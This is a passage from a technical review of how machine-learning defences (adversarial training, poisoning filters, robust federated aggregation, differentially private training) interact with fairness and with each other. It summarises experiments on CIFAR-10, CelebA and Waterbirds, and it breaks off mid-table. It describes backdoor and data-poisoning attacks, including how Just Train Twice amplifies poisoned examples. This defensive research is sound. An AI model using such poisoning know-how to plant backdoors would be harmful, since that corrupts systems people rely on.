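If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model can lose at most 0.95 points of accuracy, which puts it at 94.05%, and still be worth building. That limit doesn't account for the computation needed to train the robust model, which can reportedly easily be 100 to more than 1,000 times higher.

Two changes to the assumptions push the answer in opposite directions. Successful attacks may cost more than ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues note that a borrower approved by mistake may repay the money, whereas a criminal may have moved it abroad. If an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, their equation gives

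$$z=\frac{k\,A\,p}{1-p+k\,p}$$

For k = 10, the robust model breaks even at an accuracy of 86.3%, but real robust models fail under attack much more often than the equation assumes. Ilyas and colleagues measured a 4.4-point loss and 70.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With those figures and equal costs, attacks would have to make up about 5.9% of inputs before the robust network did better.

The calculation also counts all ordinary errors equally, no matter which users they affect. Suppose a robust filter loses 0.95 points of accuracy overall, and the whole loss falls on the 10% of users who write English as a second language. The filter's accuracy for those users drops by 9.5 points. The provider would break even on average, but those users would be much worse off.

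Raff and colleagues accept that some companies need robust models, especially where an attack is realistic and expensive and no other measure would stop it. Measures outside the model can burden people too. An identity check, for example, doesn't change a model's predictions, but it excludes anyone without the right documents.

### Predicting side effects from their causes

Duddu and colleagues take a middle position, in which each side effect has a cause that researchers can look for. They propose that most side effects come from overfitting and memorisation. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record i, and measures how much its presence in the training data helps the model to get that record right:

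$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ included}]-\Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

If models diagnose an unusual patient correctly 90% of the time when trained on that patient's record, and 30% of the time when trained without it, the score is 0.6. Models tend to memorise records that are rare or mislabelled.

Duddu and colleagues predict a defence's side effect on a risk by looking for something that links the two. Adversarial training makes a model behave more differently on its training records than on other records. Membership inference exploits that difference, so adversarial training should make membership inference easier. Cresswell cites a study by Song and colleagues that supports this prediction. All six defences against adversarial examples that they tested made membership inference more successful. Differential privacy reduces the difference in behaviour, which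 makes membership inference harder.

The table shows some of what Duddu and colleagues found in the literature. In every row but the first, "disparity" means a gap between groups of people.

| Measure | Evasion | Poisoning | Membership inference | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Harder | Still possible | Easier | Larger, between classes |
| Removing outliers from training data | Harder | Harder | Easier for the remaining records | Larger |
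| Differential privacy | Usually easier | Disputed | Harder | Larger |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | Easier | Easier | Easier | Smaller |
| Explaining decisions | Easier | Easier | Easier | Mixed |

The last column supports the conflict view, since the three protective measures at the top all increase a disparity. But the measures also weaken one another's protection, so part of the conflict is between different kinds of security. Removing outliers, for example, exposes other records to membership inference, because the retrained model memorises a new set of unusual cases.

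The approach agrees with most published results, but this is weak evidence because Duddu and colleagues took the links from much of the same literature. They therefore tested two predictions about combinations nobody had studied. The first was that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder for an attacker to reconstruct people's records from its outputs. They trained a model on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and to keep a second network from guessing the person's race or sex from its answers.

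The attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted. Fairness also improved. The worse-off group's rate of favourable outcomes rose from 46.5% to 93.7% of the other group's rate for race, and from 29.7% to 90.5% for sex. Accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. Duddu and colleagues also correctly predicted that the privacy benefit would disappear when each record had more attributes. With 20 attributes instead of ten, the reconstruction error was 0.93 for both models.

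They also predicted that explanations would reveal the make-up of the training data, but that this effect would fade as the number of attributes grew. To test this, an attacker who saw only explanations tried to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the training records. With 15 attributes and one common method of explanation, the attacker was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 attributes, accuracy fell to 50.4%.

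These results are encouraging, but they cover only two of the 14 untested combinations on Duddu and colleagues' list, and the researchers chose those two because the code was convenient. *Amulet* (2025), which describes a later software library for running such tests, acknowledges that a comprehensive evaluation of the causes is still missing. The framework also doesn't reliably predict whether adversarial training or differential privacy will increase disparities between groups of people. This is because one of its factors is how many classes have only a few examples, and Duddu and colleagues concede that the records in a rare class may not belong to a minority group.

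Cresswell surveyed a wider range of conflicts. He examined all ten pairs of five properties (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the ability to express uncertainty) in both directions, and in every case he found an example in which improving one property harmed the other. Some of the less obvious examples concern uncertainty, which a model can express by giving a set of answers, such as "cat or dog", built to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. Adversarial training tends to make these sets larger even for unaltered inputs, which makes them less useful to people. Forcing the sets to be equally reliable for every group also makes them larger on average.

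Cresswell concludes that harmful interactions are commonplace. His survey shows that they can happen in every direction he examined, but it is weaker evidence of how often they happen or how large they are, because he deliberately left out helpful interactions. His advice to developers applies however common harmful interactions are. He recommends ranking the properties by importance before building a system, then measuring how each change affects all of them, since a small harm to one property may be acceptable if it brings a large gain in another.

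### What happens when developers combine defences

Companies face several kinds of attack at once, so they may need several defences. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues built a system that runs defences together and measures the results (*Landseer*, 2026). They examined 35 published defences, got 11 working in the system, and tested more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10. They called a pair conflicting if combining the two defences made at least one measured property worse by more than 2%.

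Earlier researchers had studied 15 pairs. Eight conflicted, including all six that included a defence against evasion, and seven did not. The table shows some of these pairs and some new ones. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner trains into a model to recognise stolen copies.

| Defences combined | Result |
|---|---|
| Filtering outliers before training, adversarial training | Both defences improved |
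| Adversarial training, a second robustness method after training | Robustness improved |
| Filtering outliers before training, watermark | No change to either |
| Differentially private training, explanations | No conflict |
| Adversarial training, removing backdoors after training | Conflict |
| Adversarial training, watermark | Conflict |
| Adversarial training, explanations | Conflict, mainly in the quality of explanations |

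The timing of a defence seems to matter. Removing suspicious material before adversarial training helped, while removing it afterwards caused a conflict. However, the first step discarded training examples and the second removed parts of the trained network, so the difference in method could explain the results instead. Order can also matter within a stage. When Sharma and colleagues also trained the network adversarially, the watermark was easier to detect if they had filtered outliers before adding it. Filtering afterwards may discard some of the watermarked examples.

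The results also show how well researchers can predict interactions. An earlier method from Duddu, Zhang and Asokan predicted that adversarial training would not conflict with removing backdoors, but their own experiments found a conflict, and Sharma and colleagues confirmed it. The two teams disagreed about how adversarial training interacts with explanations, perhaps because they used different explanation methods and data. The categories "adversarial training" and "explanation" may therefore be too broad for reliable predictions, and a developer would still need to test the exact tools.

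None of the pairs that Sharma and colleagues reported included a tool for fairness between groups, and CIFAR-10 contains no data about people. Their results therefore help show whether security measures work together and whether explanations remain accurate, but not whether combined defences treat people unequally. They also kept each defence's original settings. Different settings might reduce some of the conflicts, but searching for them would have multiplied the number of experiments.

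### What the disagreement turns on

The two sides could settle part of their dispute by finding out whether better methods remove the harm. Some conflicts may be unavoidable. Duddu and colleagues cite results showing that a model can't achieve both group fairness and differential privacy, although other researchers have found compromises that reduce accuracy somewhat. Duddu and colleagues also cite a method designed to combine adversarial training with group fairness. If methods like this kept moving the Pareto front outwards, it would show that many of the reported conflicts came from comparisons with inefficient models. If the front stopped moving despite serious effort, or someone proved that it couldn't move, the conflict view would be much stronger.

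It also matters whether the harm falls on people or only on classes of object, and Duddu and colleagues' evidence about adversarial training concerns classes. To show unfairness, researchers need data showing who the people are and how each mistake affects them.

The remaining question is whether a measure outside the model could provide the same security. A company could compare a robust model with an ordinary model behind an access check, setting both to stop the same share of attacks. It could then count how many honest users in each group receive wrong answers or lose access. If the access check harmed fewer people in the worst-off group, the company could secure the system without retraining the model. If the check turned away people who lacked the right documents, it would only have changed who is harmed.

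## Does adversarial training make models less fair?

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier's accuracy more uneven across classes of object. Accuracy on cats, for example, falls much further than accuracy on cars. It is less certain whether the same happens across groups of people, because most of the research has used pictures of animals, vehicles and digits. Uneven accuracy matters for security as well as fairness, since an attacker who can choose a target will pick the easiest class. A self-driving car that recognises trucks under attack but misses pedestrians isn't safe, even if its average accuracy is high.

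### Cats and cars

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained one network design on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once adversarially. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each of its ten classes, so no class is at a disadvantage because it is rare. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows the two classes with the lowest accuracy after normal training and the two with the highest.

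| Class | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

Adversarial training widened the gap in standard accuracy between cars and cats from 9.5 points to 28.7. The ordinary network had no gap in robust accuracy because it got every attacked image wrong. Adversarial training made every class more robust, but cats gained the least robustness of the ten classes and lost the most standard accuracy. The adversarially trained network gets about one in three unattacked cat pictures wrong.

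Proportionally, errors rose no more for cats than for cars. The error rate for cats went from 11.3% to 34.8%, or 3.1 times as high, and the rate for cars went from 1.8% to 6.1%, or 3.4 times as high. The number of added mistakes seems a better measure of harm, and it was 23.5 per hundred cats compared with 4.3 per hundred cars. Still, the wider gap may simply be a by-product of lower accuracy. In that case, anything else that tripled the errors would have widened it too. Xu and colleagues considered this possibility and built a theoretical model partly to test it.

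The pattern appears in more than one network. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found gaps in accuracy between classes in ordinary networks on six data sets, and larger gaps after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The same classes tended to have low accuracy across network designs. On CIFAR-10, the patterns of class accuracy for any two designs had a similarity above 0.93, where 1 means identical, and changing the training settings made little difference. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

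Benz and colleagues conclude that the gaps between classes come mainly from the data, because some classes look alike. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 families, most mistakes confused classes within the same family. They also used the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to train networks on images with mostly robust features and on images with mostly non-robust ones. The gaps appeared in both cases, so cats don't seem to fare worse just because recognizing them depends more on non-robust features.

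The class that does worst can change with the kind of damage. Cats did worst under attack, but dogs did worst under most natural kinds of damage, such as frost. Protecting the class that is weakest under attack may therefore not protect the one that is weakest under natural damage.

### Why the harder class loses

Xu and colleagues' model has two classes whose examples follow bell curves of different widths. It works with any number of features, but this example needs only one. Suppose the two classes are equally common. The easier class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the harder class is centred at +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier assigns everything to the left of a single boundary to the easier class.

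1. Ordinary training puts the boundary where the two curves cross, at −0.34. It is left of the midpoint because the wider curve extends further towards the other class.
2. Now let an attacker change the feature by up to 1. The most damaging attack moves every example by 1 towards the other class, which puts the centres at −1 and +1 and leaves the widths unchanged.
3. At the old boundary, there are now about twice as many examples of the easier class as of the harder one. Moving the boundary slightly to the right therefore corrects two mistakes on the easier class for every new mistake on the harder class.
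4. This continues to pay off until the boundary reaches the point where the shifted curves cross, at 0.24.

In general, if the centres are at −c and +c, the easier class has a standard deviation of 1 and the harder class has a standard deviation of K, the best boundary is

$$t(c)=-\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,c\;+\;K\sqrt{\frac{4c^2}{(K^2-1)^2}+\frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1}}$$

An attack of size ε replaces c with c − ε. Xu and colleagues prove that this always moves the boundary towards the harder class, provided that ε is smaller than c. The error rates in the example are:

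| Examples | Ordinary boundary (−0.34) | Robust boundary (0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Easier class, unaltered | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Harder class, unaltered | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Average, unaltered | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| Easier class, attacked | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Harder class, attacked | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Average, attacked | 25.3% | 23.0% |

On unaltered examples, the average error rises by only 1.6 points, but the gap between the classes grows from about 7 points to nearly 18. So the gap can widen for reasons other than lower accuracy. The harder class also does worse under attack than it did before robust training, so only the easier class benefits.

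That is harsher than the result on CIFAR-10, where every class lost standard accuracy and gained robust accuracy. Xu and colleagues get closer to the CIFAR-10 result by adding weak features that a robust classifier has to ignore, like those in the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues. Errors on unaltered examples then rise for both classes, and more for the harder one.

None of this proves that cats are hard to classify because their pictures vary more. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, instead emphasise how close a class is to other classes. Their adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 71.9% on ships and 21.2% on cats, and it mostly confused cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another. With ten classes, one can be hard simply because it is close to several others, which a two-class model can't represent.

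### When one class is rare

Real data sets often contain far more examples of one class than another. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, modeled this imbalance with two bell-shaped classes of the same width, one R times as common as the other. This let them separate the accuracy that every class loses when a model is made robust from the additional loss for the rare class.

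In one of their examples there are four strong features, with class centres at −1 and +1, and 48 weak ones, with centres at −0.5 and +0.5. All have a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.75, which is enough to reverse the weak features but not the strong ones, so the best robust classifier uses only the strong ones. Its error rate on unaltered examples of the rarer class is

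$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln R}{2\sqrt{m}\,(\eta-\varepsilon)}-\sqrt{m}\,\eta\right)$$

where m = 4 is the number of strong features, η = 1 is the distance of their centres from zero, ε = 0.75 is the size of the attack, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The second term reflects how well the strong features separate the classes. The first reflects how far the classifier favours the commoner class, and for that class it has a minus sign. When R is about 7.4, ln R is 2, the two terms cancel, and the error rate is Φ(0), or 50%.

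| Error rate on unaltered examples | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classes equally common, either class | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| One class 7.4 times as common: rarer class | 0.009% | 50% |
| One class 7.4 times as common: commoner class | 0.001% | 0.003% |

Making the classifier robust lowers its accuracy by about 2.3 points on each class when the classes are equally common. If one class is rarer, nearly all the loss is in that class. The robust classifier is the best one for inputs in which an attacker has weakened every strong feature by three quarters. When the evidence is that weak, the frequency of each class has more influence on the answer.

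Whether adversarial training makes a model less fair depends on how the data are distributed. Hu and colleagues also studied heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. For example, a classifier might use one feature, centred at −3 for the more common class and +3 for the rarer one, with a ratio of two to one between the classes and an attacker who can shift the feature by 1. With bell curves of standard deviation 1, making the classifier robust moves the best boundary from 0.12 to 0.17, towards the rarer class. With Cauchy distributions, a standard heavy-tailed kind, the boundary moves away from the rarer class, from 0.57 to 0.43, and the gap in error rates between the classes shrinks from 3.8 percentage points to 2.8.

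The direction changes because a Cauchy curve is almost flat far from its centre, so an input near the midpoint between the two classes' centres is weak evidence for either class. An attack moves the centres closer together, which puts the same input on a steeper part of the curves and makes it stronger evidence. If the imbalance is extreme, both the ordinary and the robust classifier assign every input to the more common class, so robustness makes no difference.

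Hu and colleagues then tested handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, with one class two, five or ten times as common as the other. Adversarial training widened the gap in standard accuracy whenever the classes were unequal. The effect grew with the imbalance on the digits, but on CIFAR-10 it nearly disappeared at the higher ratios because the ordinary network already misclassified almost every example of the rarer class. The researchers suspect that CIFAR-10 behaves more like the heavy-tailed case, and they found that its images are more scattered than the digits. The tests used simple models and measured only standard accuracy.

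Training against larger attacks may make a model's performance less equal across classes. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) cites experiments from 2022 in which it did. The experiments support this claim better than the theory does, because Hu and colleagues report serious errors in Ma and colleagues' 2022 proof on the subject.

### Equal error rates can make attacks easier

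A developer could try to fix the problem by forcing the classes to have equal error rates. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, show that this can make a model easier to attack. They use the same kind of model as Xu and colleagues, with one narrow bell curve and one wide one, so the earlier example still applies. The boundary that gives the two classes equal error rates on unaltered examples is at

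$$-2+\frac{4}{K+1}=-0.67$$

where 4 is the distance between the centres and K = 2. Both classes then have an error rate of 9.1%. But robustness requires moving the boundary to the right of −0.34, and equality requires moving it to the left. The average error under attack rises from 25.3% with the ordinary boundary to 28.6% with the equal one.

The boundary at −0.67 also reverses the inequality under attack, giving the easier class an error rate of 36.9% and the harder class 20.2%. Making the error rates under attack equal would require a boundary at −0.33. No single boundary can therefore give the two classes both equal standard accuracy and equal robust accuracy, although Xu and colleagues' definition of robust fairness requires both.

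Tran and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to the distance between the examples and the boundary. Of all boundaries between the two centres, the one with equal error rates is closest to the examples on average, so an attacker can push a typical example across it with a smaller change.

They tested this on UTK-Face, a set of face photographs, using ethnicity in one task and age band in another as both the answer to predict and the group to treat equally. During training they added a penalty for differences between groups:

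$$L(D)+\lambda\sum_{a}\left|L(D_a)-L(D)\right|$$

L(D) is the average loss over everyone, L(D_a) is the average loss for group a, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. As λ increased, the groups' error rates became more similar, overall errors increased, and the estimated distance to the boundary fell sharply. Boundary errors, which are correct answers that an attack can reverse, were up to 9% higher in the networks trained for fairness.

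Tran and colleagues combined adversarial training with the penalty and found that the two worked against each other. Training against larger attacks increased the distance to the boundary but also increased errors on unaltered faces. A stronger penalty reduced the distance again.

They call the conflict unavoidable, but they found a way to reduce it. The usual loss functions put no limit on the loss from a single example, so a few examples far on the wrong side of the boundary can move it a long way. The ramp loss limits the loss on each example to 1. Networks trained with it and the fairness penalty had lower errors under attack than those trained with an unlimited loss. At least part of the conflict in real networks therefore comes from the choice of loss function.

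### Changing the weights and the attacks

Most attempts to close the gap change how much each class counts in adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{k} w_k\,R_k(\theta)$$

Here R_k is the average loss of class k under attack, and the weights w_k add up to 1. Standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 amounts to using equal weights.

Benz and colleagues adjusted each class's weight after every pass through the data, adding 0.05 if the class's accuracy was below average and subtracting 0.05 if it was above. The worst class's standard accuracy went from about 30 points below average to about 10 points below, while average standard accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%.

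The results under attack were less encouraging. Robust accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points, but average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so the other nine classes must have lost an average of about 10 points each.

Giving one class a very large weight is even worse. When Benz and colleagues gave cats 100 times the weight of any other class in an ordinarily trained network, accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%. A car maker who tried to protect pedestrians this way could end up with a system that misses many other things.

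Xu and colleagues had more success by splitting robust error into standard errors and boundary errors. When they raised only the weight on boundary errors for deer, those errors fell but standard errors on deer rose. Training on larger attacks against deer reduced boundary errors without this side effect. Their method, Fair Robust Learning, therefore regularly tests each class on images held back from training, gives more weight to classes with too many standard errors, and raises the attack limit, up to 16 out of 255, for classes with too many boundary errors.

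The table gives Xu and colleagues' results for one network design on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between accuracy and robustness, set here to favour robustness. The first row differs by a point from the earlier figure for cats because their tables differ slightly from each other.

| Data and training | Average standard accuracy | Worst-class standard accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
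|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 80.4% | 60.9% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, new weights | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, larger attacks | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 90.6% | 80.2% | 53.6% | 26.3% |
| SVHN, both | 92.3% | 87.2% | 56.1% | 36.0% |

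On CIFAR-10, using both tools raised worst-class robust accuracy by 13.2 points and lowered average standard accuracy by 1.5 points. TRADES had higher average robust accuracy but did much less for the worst class, so the improvement isn't just a result of more robustness overall. On SVHN, all four figures improved, so the original network was not on the Pareto front. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, worst-class robust accuracy rose from 21.2% to 32.9%, while the average fell by a point.

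Some of the gain from Fair Robust Learning may come from extra training, because the method starts with a network that has already had adversarial training and trains it further. The robust accuracies are also upper bounds, because they come from a 20-step attack. Even taking the figures as they are, the worst class in CIFAR-10 is still nearly 17 points below average under attack, compared with 26 before.

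Later methods differ mostly in how they choose the weights and attack limits. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several. CFA adjusts the attacks for each class during training, and *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* reports that it improves performance on the worst class while keeping the average steady. WAT concentrates on whichever class is doing worst. DAFA shifts robustness between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, which makes sense if similarity between classes causes the difficulty.

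Zhi and colleagues object that most of these methods set the weights by rules of thumb, separately from training the network. Their method finds the most damaging weights within a set distance of the original class frequencies and trains the network against those. With a distance of zero, this is standard adversarial training, and a larger distance puts more weight on the worst-performing classes. They report better results than earlier methods on several data sets. The method in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* instead penalises the pattern of mistakes between classes under attack.

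A recent audit suggests that the gap is still common in robust models. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. It scored each class by how confidently a model chose the right answer, which gives a lower limit on the change an attacker would need. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the models and dogs in the other four. The models used general robust training methods, so the audit shows what a developer gets by downloading a well-known robust model, but it does not test methods designed for fairness.

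Shah and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes, which they take as evidence that robustness and fairness conflict. Their figures allow a more favourable reading. The model with the smallest gap, 0.11, averaged 0.105. The model with the highest average, 0.526, had a gap of 0.32, but every class scored higher than in the first model, since even its worst class scored 0.335, more than twice the score of the first model's best class.

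Inequality relative to the average was lowest in the five models with the highest scores. The scores exaggerate the differences between models because they depend on how confident a model is. The two models just compared had robust accuracies of 73.7% and 78.8% on RobustBench, which are much closer than their scores.

### From classes to people

Nearly all of this evidence concerns kinds of objects rather than groups of people. Xu and colleagues suggest that a robustly trained face recognition system might protect some ethnic communities less than others, but their experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The medical experiments of Mouton and colleagues, described earlier, showed how much adversarial training reduces performance on average, but not which patients are affected.

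Tran and colleagues' face experiments involve people, but they mainly test whether fairness reduces robustness, rather than the reverse. Their models also predicted the same characteristic that defined the groups. A hiring or medical model predicts something else, and every group contains people with each possible answer. Tran and colleagues warn that predicting such characteristics from faces is a flawed task that raises serious ethical concerns.

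Under this theory, robust training could harm a group whose photographs vary more, perhaps because they come from many kinds of camera. That group could correspond to the wide bell curve, and training might move the boundary at its expense. But a group that contains both answers has examples on each side of the boundary, and some of them could benefit.

A gap in accuracy between classes can also become a gap between groups of people, as with the spam filter and second-language writers. Suppose that 10% of patients in one group and 30% in another have a disease, and that adversarial training makes a model miss an extra fifth of the people who have it. The overall error rate then rises by 2 percentage points in the first group and 6 in the second. A hospital would need to know this before using the more robust model.

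## Filtering data and protecting privacy: the cost to people who are rare in the data

Adversarial training gives a model harder examples to learn from, whereas defences against poisoning and membership inference usually drop some examples or limit how much the model can learn from each one. These defences act most strongly on unusual records, and often fail to distinguish an attacker's record from one that describes someone from a small group.

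### Filtering out poisoned examples

According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, filters that clean training data rely on the idea that a poisoned example must differ from the others to have an effect. The defender therefore doesn't need to know what the attacker wanted.

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter called EPIc. During training, EPIc repeatedly compares the examples' gradients, which show how each example would change the model's parameters, and drops the examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest.

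The experiments used two image datasets. In Waterbirds, the model classifies birds as land birds or water birds, and the smallest group is water birds shown on land. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, the model classifies people as blond or not blond, and the smallest group is blond men. The main attack planted a backdoor by giving 1% of the training examples a trigger pattern and a wrong label.

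EPIc eventually removed nearly all the poisoned examples. It removed water birds on land, the smallest group, at about the same rate, and the largest groups at a much lower rate. The rate for land birds on water, which are over three times as common as water birds on land, was in between.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured how removing people in the small groups affected accuracy by comparing EPIc with a version that kept them all.

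| Data and attack | Worst-group accuracy, small groups spared | Worst-group accuracy, standard EPIc | Average accuracy, small groups spared | Average accuracy, standard EPIc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, attack on chosen images | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 14.3 points lower with the standard filter, while average accuracy hardly changed. Removing the blond men added almost no security, since the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time in both versions. The Waterbirds results are less certain because each figure is an average of three runs that varied by several points.

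The version that spared small groups isn't a practical defence, because the researchers had to give it each example's group and whether that example was poisoned.

### When help for small groups helps the attacker

The same confusion affects methods meant to make models fairer. Developers often don't know which group each training example belongs to, so some methods pick out examples on which a model does poorly, on the assumption that many of them come from small groups. Just Train Twice, for example, trains one model and then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong.

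On CelebA, this method picked out 96.7% of the blond men and only 9.8% of the larger groups, as intended, but it also picked out 99.9% of the poisoned examples. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues kept the poisoned examples out of the selection by hand. On Waterbirds, selecting poisoned examples raised the backdoor's success rate from 0.5% to 20.4%.

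They also prove that the mistake is unavoidable in one simplified case. The attacker takes examples from the group that the model finds easiest and reverses their labels. Let μ_c be the average probability that the first model gives to the label on a small group's examples, μ_p the average it gives to the label on the poisoned ones, and σ the standard deviation within each set. Then a poisoned example has a higher loss than a genuine one with a probability of more than 1 − α, provided that

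$$\sigma\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}-1}\ \cdot\ \frac{\mu_c-\mu_p}{2}$$

Suppose the first model assigns an average probability of 40% to the correct label of a blond man and 2% to the false label of a poisoned example. For the result to hold 95% of the time (α = 0.05), the standard deviation of these probabilities across examples can be at most about 3 percentage points. In real models they probably vary more than that, so the guarantee covers a narrow case.

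The proof also counts more against methods that amplify hard examples than against filters. If poisoned examples always have the highest loss, a method that amplifies everything above a cut-off can't include the small group without including the poison. A filter could in principle set its cut-off between the two, removing the poison and keeping the small group. EPIc didn't achieve this, though it compares gradients rather than losses.

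Combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues set the filter to remove most of the poison, too few examples from the small groups remained for the fairness method to help. A more lenient filter left poison that the fairness method then amplified. *FR-Train* (2020) had reported something similar for data about people, including criminal defendants and census respondents. Cleaning the data before applying a fairness method didn't always improve accuracy and fairness, and could lower them.

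More promising defences use extra information. Some compare the training data with a small set of ten to 1,000 trusted examples. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that this could work if the trusted set represented every group well, but acknowledge that such a set may be hard to collect. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes removing suspicious records from one subgroup of one class at a time, retraining the model and testing it on clean data. This helps locate the subgroup with the most poison, so the defender is less likely to discard genuine records from the others. But the defender has to know who belongs to which subgroup.

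### Unusual clients in federated learning

In federated learning, the training data stay with many clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a central server. The server averages the updates and sends back an improved model. Because the server never sees the data, it can't filter them, and a malicious client can send any update.

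Servers can defend themselves with robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average of updates with a rule that ignores extreme ones. Suppose nine hospitals each send a number for one of the model's parameters. Seven send 1 and two send 3.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | 1.44 |
| Median | 1 |
| Average after dropping the two highest and two lowest | 1 |

Under either robust rule, the two hospitals have no influence on the result. That is the right outcome if an attacker controls them, but if they are the only two that treat mainly patients from a particular ethnic group, the model learns nothing from what makes those patients different. The server cannot distinguish the two cases from the nine numbers it receives, because they are the same in both.

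Other rules measure the distance between whole updates. Multi-Krum, for example, selects the updates closest to their neighbours. According to *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey, such rules assume that every client's data come from the same distribution, and are unsuitable when the data differ. *ByzFL* (2025), which describes a software library for testing these defences, also warns that they can discard honest updates as outliers and make training less effective. Its remedy is to reduce the differences between updates before applying the rule. This should keep more honest clients in, but their updates may then carry less of what was distinctive about their data.

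Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested three defences: the median, an average that excludes extreme values, and SparseFed. They found harm to small groups consistent with what they had seen with EPIc. They measured the loss of accuracy instead of removal rates because these defences act on updates and never remove individual records.

The harm probably depends on how a group is spread among the clients. If every hospital treats a few patients from the group, no hospital's update will look strange, but those patients may have little influence on any update. If most of them attend the same two hospitals, robust aggregation could exclude nearly all of the group's data by rejecting those hospitals' updates.

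### How private training works

Differential privacy limits every record's influence on the model, even when nobody suspects the record of being poisoned. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here ε is a limit on privacy loss, not the size of a change to an image. The other number, δ, is tiny, often 0.00001. If we ignore δ, ε = 1 means that one record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, while ε = 8 allows a factor of almost 3,000.

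Strong privacy guarantees reduce accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 summary of results on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy was over 99% without privacy guarantees, but only 60% with ε at about 1. Getting above 80% required an ε of about 8.

The standard method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It repeats five steps:

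1. Pick a random batch of records.
2. Compute the gradient g for each record separately.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a limit C, shorten it to C without changing its direction:

$$\text{clip}(g)=g\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\|g\|}\right)$$

4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise in proportion to C.
5. Use the result to adjust the model's parameters.

Clipping ensures that no record can contribute more than C. The noise can then hide whether any particular record was there.

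Gradients tend to be largest for the records a model gets wrong, and these often come from groups that are rare in the data. Suppose a batch of 100 records has 95 from the majority, with gradients of size 0.8, and five from a minority, with gradients of size 4. For simplicity, assume the gradients within each group point the same way and the noise has a standard deviation of twice the clipping limit.

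| Clipping limit | Majority's total | Minority's total | Minority's share | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 20 | 21% | 0 |
| 1 | 76 | 5 | 6% | 2 |
| 4 | 76 | 20 | 21% | 8 |

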